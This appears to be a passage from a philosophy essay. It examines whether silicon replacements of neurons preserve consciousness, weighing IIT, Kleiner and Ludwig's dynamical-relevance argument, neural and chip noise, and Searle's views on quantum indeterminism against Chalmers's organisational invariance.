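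In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared two small systems of two-state units. One was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other exactly. The two systems did the same things, but according to IIT they did not have the same experience, regardless of what the simulated system did. The researchers conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the person's neurons, without reproducing the experience. If the units in their example were strictly deterministic, however, the 2026 formula would give both systems zero at that scale, so the comparison would need repeating with noisy units.

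Whether this contradicts organisational invariance depends on what counts as an isomorph. Chalmers thinks an ordinary computer can have the right organisation, because its memory can hold a separate element for each neuron, whose states affect one another through the processor. If he is right, IIT contradicts his principle. A defender of IIT could instead say that the stored numbers aren't physical parts with the neurons' causal powers, so the computer isn't an isomorph.

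That answer leaves some conflict, because IIT also applies to the units inside each chip. If units smaller than a whole chip form a set with a higher score, that set is the conscious one. Two brains could then have the same transition probabilities from neuron to neuron and still differ in experience, which would contradict organisational invariance at the level of neurons, where Chalmers thinks it probably holds.

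### Shanahan's reply to integrated information theory

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) adapts the replacement story to test IIT. In his version, tiny robots send a neuron's incoming signals to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back its output. As the computer takes over neighbouring neurons, it also takes over the connections between them, so the physical feedback loops that IIT requires for consciousness gradually disappear. Chips wired together like neurons would keep those loops, so they wouldn't test the theory.

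The patient in Shanahan's story is Tononi, the founder of IIT, who doesn't know about the procedure. The resulting person, "Twin Tononi", still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan of his own head. He can refuse to believe the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism, the view that the right organisation is enough for consciousness. Shanahan thinks he would give up the objection, since Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he can't doubt. A defender of IIT has to say that the twin is wrong to think he feels anything.

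Shanahan also imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to become digital for a while, undergo torture, and have the memory erased before he returns to his neurons. If IIT is right, Tononi would feel nothing while digital, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would take the offer. Refusing it would show little about whether someone believes IIT, because even a person who was 95 per cent sure of the theory would be accepting a 5 per cent risk of feeling the torture.

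His better argument is about why people say they are conscious. They don't base the claim on a measurement of their brain's Φ. The brain and its simulation produce the claim through matching chains of cause and effect, and would produce the same claim whether Φ was high or low. Noise changes this only slightly, because if the simulation has the right probabilities, Twin Tononi is as likely as Tononi to say that he is conscious, though he may say it at a different moment.

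Shanahan takes IIT to predict that experience would fade gradually, which would put the half-converted patient in the same position as Joe. The theory might also predict sudden changes, because it holds that only the highest-scoring set of units is conscious. When Albantakis and colleagues slightly altered their six-unit lattice, that set shrank to four units. If replacing one more neuron had a similar effect in a brain, a large part of someone's experience could disappear at once, which Chalmers finds as implausible as gradual fading.

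### Would a well-made chip leave consciousness nothing to do?

As it stands, the mathematics of IIT calculates an experience from physical events without changing those events. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, consider this a fault in the mathematics. They call consciousness dynamically relevant if a conscious system changes over time in a different way from what a physical theory alone predicts. They then argue as follows:

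1. Suppose consciousness is dynamically relevant.
2. If a computer system were conscious, its consciousness would change the course of its computation.
3. Engineers design and test processors to follow a specification, and they exclude or suppress anything that would make a processor depart from it.
4. Artificial intelligence systems run on such processors.
5. So consciousness can't change the course of their computation, and they aren't conscious.

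The same reasoning would apply to a silicon brain made of tested chips. It would also mean that a machine's claim to be conscious could never be due to its being conscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig support the first premise with an example. A researcher briefly shows a woman an image, and she presses a button to report whether she consciously saw it. If her experience makes no difference to whether she presses, the press is not evidence about her experience. Nothing else researchers could measure would be evidence either, so the science of consciousness would be impossible.

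This is a good reason to think experience is connected to behaviour, but the argument needs more than that, as one of their illustrations shows. A simple theory might predict a car's path from its steering and pedals without accounting for its load. A heavy box in the boot changes the path, so the load is dynamically relevant with respect to that theory, but the loaded car still obeys the laws of physics. Experience could affect a button press in a similar way, as part of how the brain is organised, without making any neuron do something that physics wouldn't predict.

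The formal proof does not account for this difference. According to the proof, if consciousness makes a system depart from a higher-level theory, such as neuroscience, it must also make the system depart from the underlying physics. That follows only if the two theories would otherwise predict the same thing. If the neuroscience is merely incomplete, the brain can depart from it and still follow the physics exactly.

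The second premise has a gap too. Consciousness might move a few electrons inside a chip without turning a 0 into a 1, and the chip would still pass every test. Kleiner and Ludwig rule this out by assuming that a system's computation, together with anything at a higher level, determines whether an artificial intelligence is conscious. This is close to assuming organisational invariance for computers, and someone who thinks silicon is the wrong material has no reason to accept that.

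The third premise relies partly on tests that engineers run before a chip goes into use. Those tests could miss an effect of consciousness that occurs only when the chip is part of a conscious system. A better reason to accept the premise is that a digital chip's voltages for 0 and 1 are so far apart that a weak influence probably wouldn't change its output.

### What neural noise could hide

Neurons have no specification, and much of what they do looks random, so an influence of consciousness would be harder to rule out in them. Beck and Eccles proposed that a conscious intention can raise a synapse's chance of releasing transmitter. If it raised that chance only from 50 to 50.1 per cent, a researcher watching one synapse would need about a million spikes to notice the change, which would take more than a day at ten spikes a second. But if the same intention acted on a million synapses at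 once, and each received one spike, it would cause about 1,000 extra releases, while the total normally varies by about 500. An influence that was almost undetectable at one synapse could therefore make a real difference to the brain.

An influence could also leave every synapse's average unchanged and affect only which synapses release together. Each synapse would look random by itself, so researchers would have to record many at the same time and compare them with what the person was doing to find the pattern. But the possibility that noise hides such effects is not evidence that they exist.

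If there were such an effect, a silicon part would have to reproduce the extra tenth of a percentage point, or the correlations between synapses, to be a stochastic isomorph. Organisational invariance could still be true even if no chip could do this.

Engineers might instead measure the effect and write it into the chips' specification, so that the silicon brain matched the original brain's probabilities. Kleiner and Ludwig's argument would still imply that the silicon brain wasn't conscious, because the chips would produce the effect by following their specification, leaving nothing for consciousness to change. Kleiner and Ludwig would then be rejecting organisational invariance outright.

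### Chips with physical noise

Kleiner and Ludwig say a deterministic system could be conscious, as long as nobody had forced it to follow a specification that leaves consciousness out. They also consider chips with built-in randomness. Testing would make such a chip follow the right probabilities, but consciousness might still determine which possible outcome occurred each time. They doubt this would give consciousness enough freedom, because they expect its effects to be systematic.

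A stronger reason to doubt this is that if consciousness selects outcomes without changing the probability of any possible series of events, it can't make any report more likely. The woman in the experiment would press the button just as often without this influence. It therefore can't provide the link between experience and the evidence for it that the first premise was supposed to secure.

Real tests aren't perfect, however, and a noisy chip might leave room for a small change in the probabilities themselves. Suppose a chip should produce a 1 on 60 per cent of occasions. A million test outputs would confirm that figure only to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so a smaller shift could go unnoticed, as it could in a synapse. In reply to a similar worry, Kleiner and Ludwig argue that manufacturing faults are mostly random, whereas the effects of consciousness should be systematic.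 But engineers design p-bits, chip components that keep switching at random, to respond to tiny disturbances. If consciousness can act through the noise in a synapse, Kleiner and Ludwig need a further reason to deny that it could act through the noise in a p-bit.

Consciousness could not act through the noise in a pseudo-random chip, because a fixed rule determines each output. So if consciousness acts through physical noise, the source of a chip's noise could matter. Kleiner and Ludwig also allow that quantum computers could be conscious if consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement, as it does in a theory by Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen.

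### Searle on choice and quantum chance

Searle connects consciousness with indeterminism differently in *Freedom and Neurobiology* (2007). He observes that people don't usually experience their reasons as forcing a decision on them. There seems to be a gap between having the reasons and deciding, and another between deciding and acting. He considers two hypotheses about what happens in the brain during these gaps.

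On the first hypothesis, each brain state is sufficient to produce the next, so the gap is an illusion. Searle finds this hard to reconcile with evolution, since conscious deliberation takes a lot of biological resources and would make no difference to what people do. On the second hypothesis, the brain leaves the decision open, and conscious reasoning helps to settle it. As far as anyone knows, the only indeterminism in nature is quantum indeterminism, so Searle infers that quantum mechanics would have to be part of the explanation of consciousness. He adds that random events at a small scale needn't make the decision itself random. He doesn't claim to know that the second hypothesis is true, and he admits that it adds the mysteries of consciousness and quantum mechanics to that of free will.

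Even if Searle is right about free will, it doesn't follow that experience requires indeterminism. On his first hypothesis, people have deterministic brains but are fully conscious and have a vivid experience of choosing. He thinks they would be mistaken only about their freedom. The usual example in the replacement argument, seeing the red of a ripe apple, doesn't involve a choice anyway.

The second hypothesis would matter to the surgeons if conscious reasoning changed the probabilities of events in the brain. A chip that didn't reproduce the change wouldn't be an isomorph. If a chip did reproduce it, the person would be as likely as before to deliberate, change his mind and say that he could have chosen otherwise. Searle could still deny that this person was conscious, but he would be relying on his older view that chips may lack the brain's causal powers. That view rejects organisational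 invariance outright and doesn't depend on indeterminism.

Mayner and colleagues also connect indeterminism with free will. In their theory, a system needs alternatives both to have a choice and to exist as a conscious whole. IIT therefore now requires alternatives even for seeing the apple, which is a much stronger claim than Searle's.

### The functionalist's answer

A functionalist can answer these views by adapting Chalmers's switch. Suppose a silicon circuit is already in control, and the switch changes only which of two noise sources it uses. One source is objectively random and the other pseudo-random, but they have the same statistics. If experience depended on real chance, flipping the switch repeatedly might make the person's experience of an apple's red come and go, yet it would make them practically no more likely to report or judge that anything had changed.

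This is the Dancing Qualia argument again, except that the source of noise changes instead of the material. The same problem arises if, under IIT, experience disappears when an exact simulation takes over, or if, on Kleiner and Ludwig's view, it disappears when a chip's specification reproduces the effects of consciousness. Penrose and Hameroff can avoid the problem only if the collapses they describe produce behaviour that no chip could match.

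Supporters of IIT can accept this consequence. Their theory starts from what they take to be essential to every experience, not from what people report, and reports could be reliable in ordinary brains even if they weren't in simulations. But they also test the theory on people, and those tests depend on reports. In 2021, Kleiner and Hoel turned this into a general objection. If someone can change a system so that a theory predicts a different experience while the reports stay the same, either the reports are no guide to experience or the theory is already false.

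Ganesh (2021) replies in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that some functionalist theories escape the objection. In these theories, experience depends only on abstract states, defined by how they lead to one another and to outputs. An engineer could rebuild a neural network with a different number of internal units while keeping the same abstract states, and these theories would predict the same experience.

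Chalmers ties experience to a finer level of organisation than Ganesh's proof addresses, so the proof doesn't cover his view. A full theory at that level might predict different experiences for two systems that gave identical reports, and Kleiner and Hoel's objection would then apply to it. The principle of organisational invariance is safer because it covers less. It doesn't apply to systems that give the same reports but have a different internal organisation.
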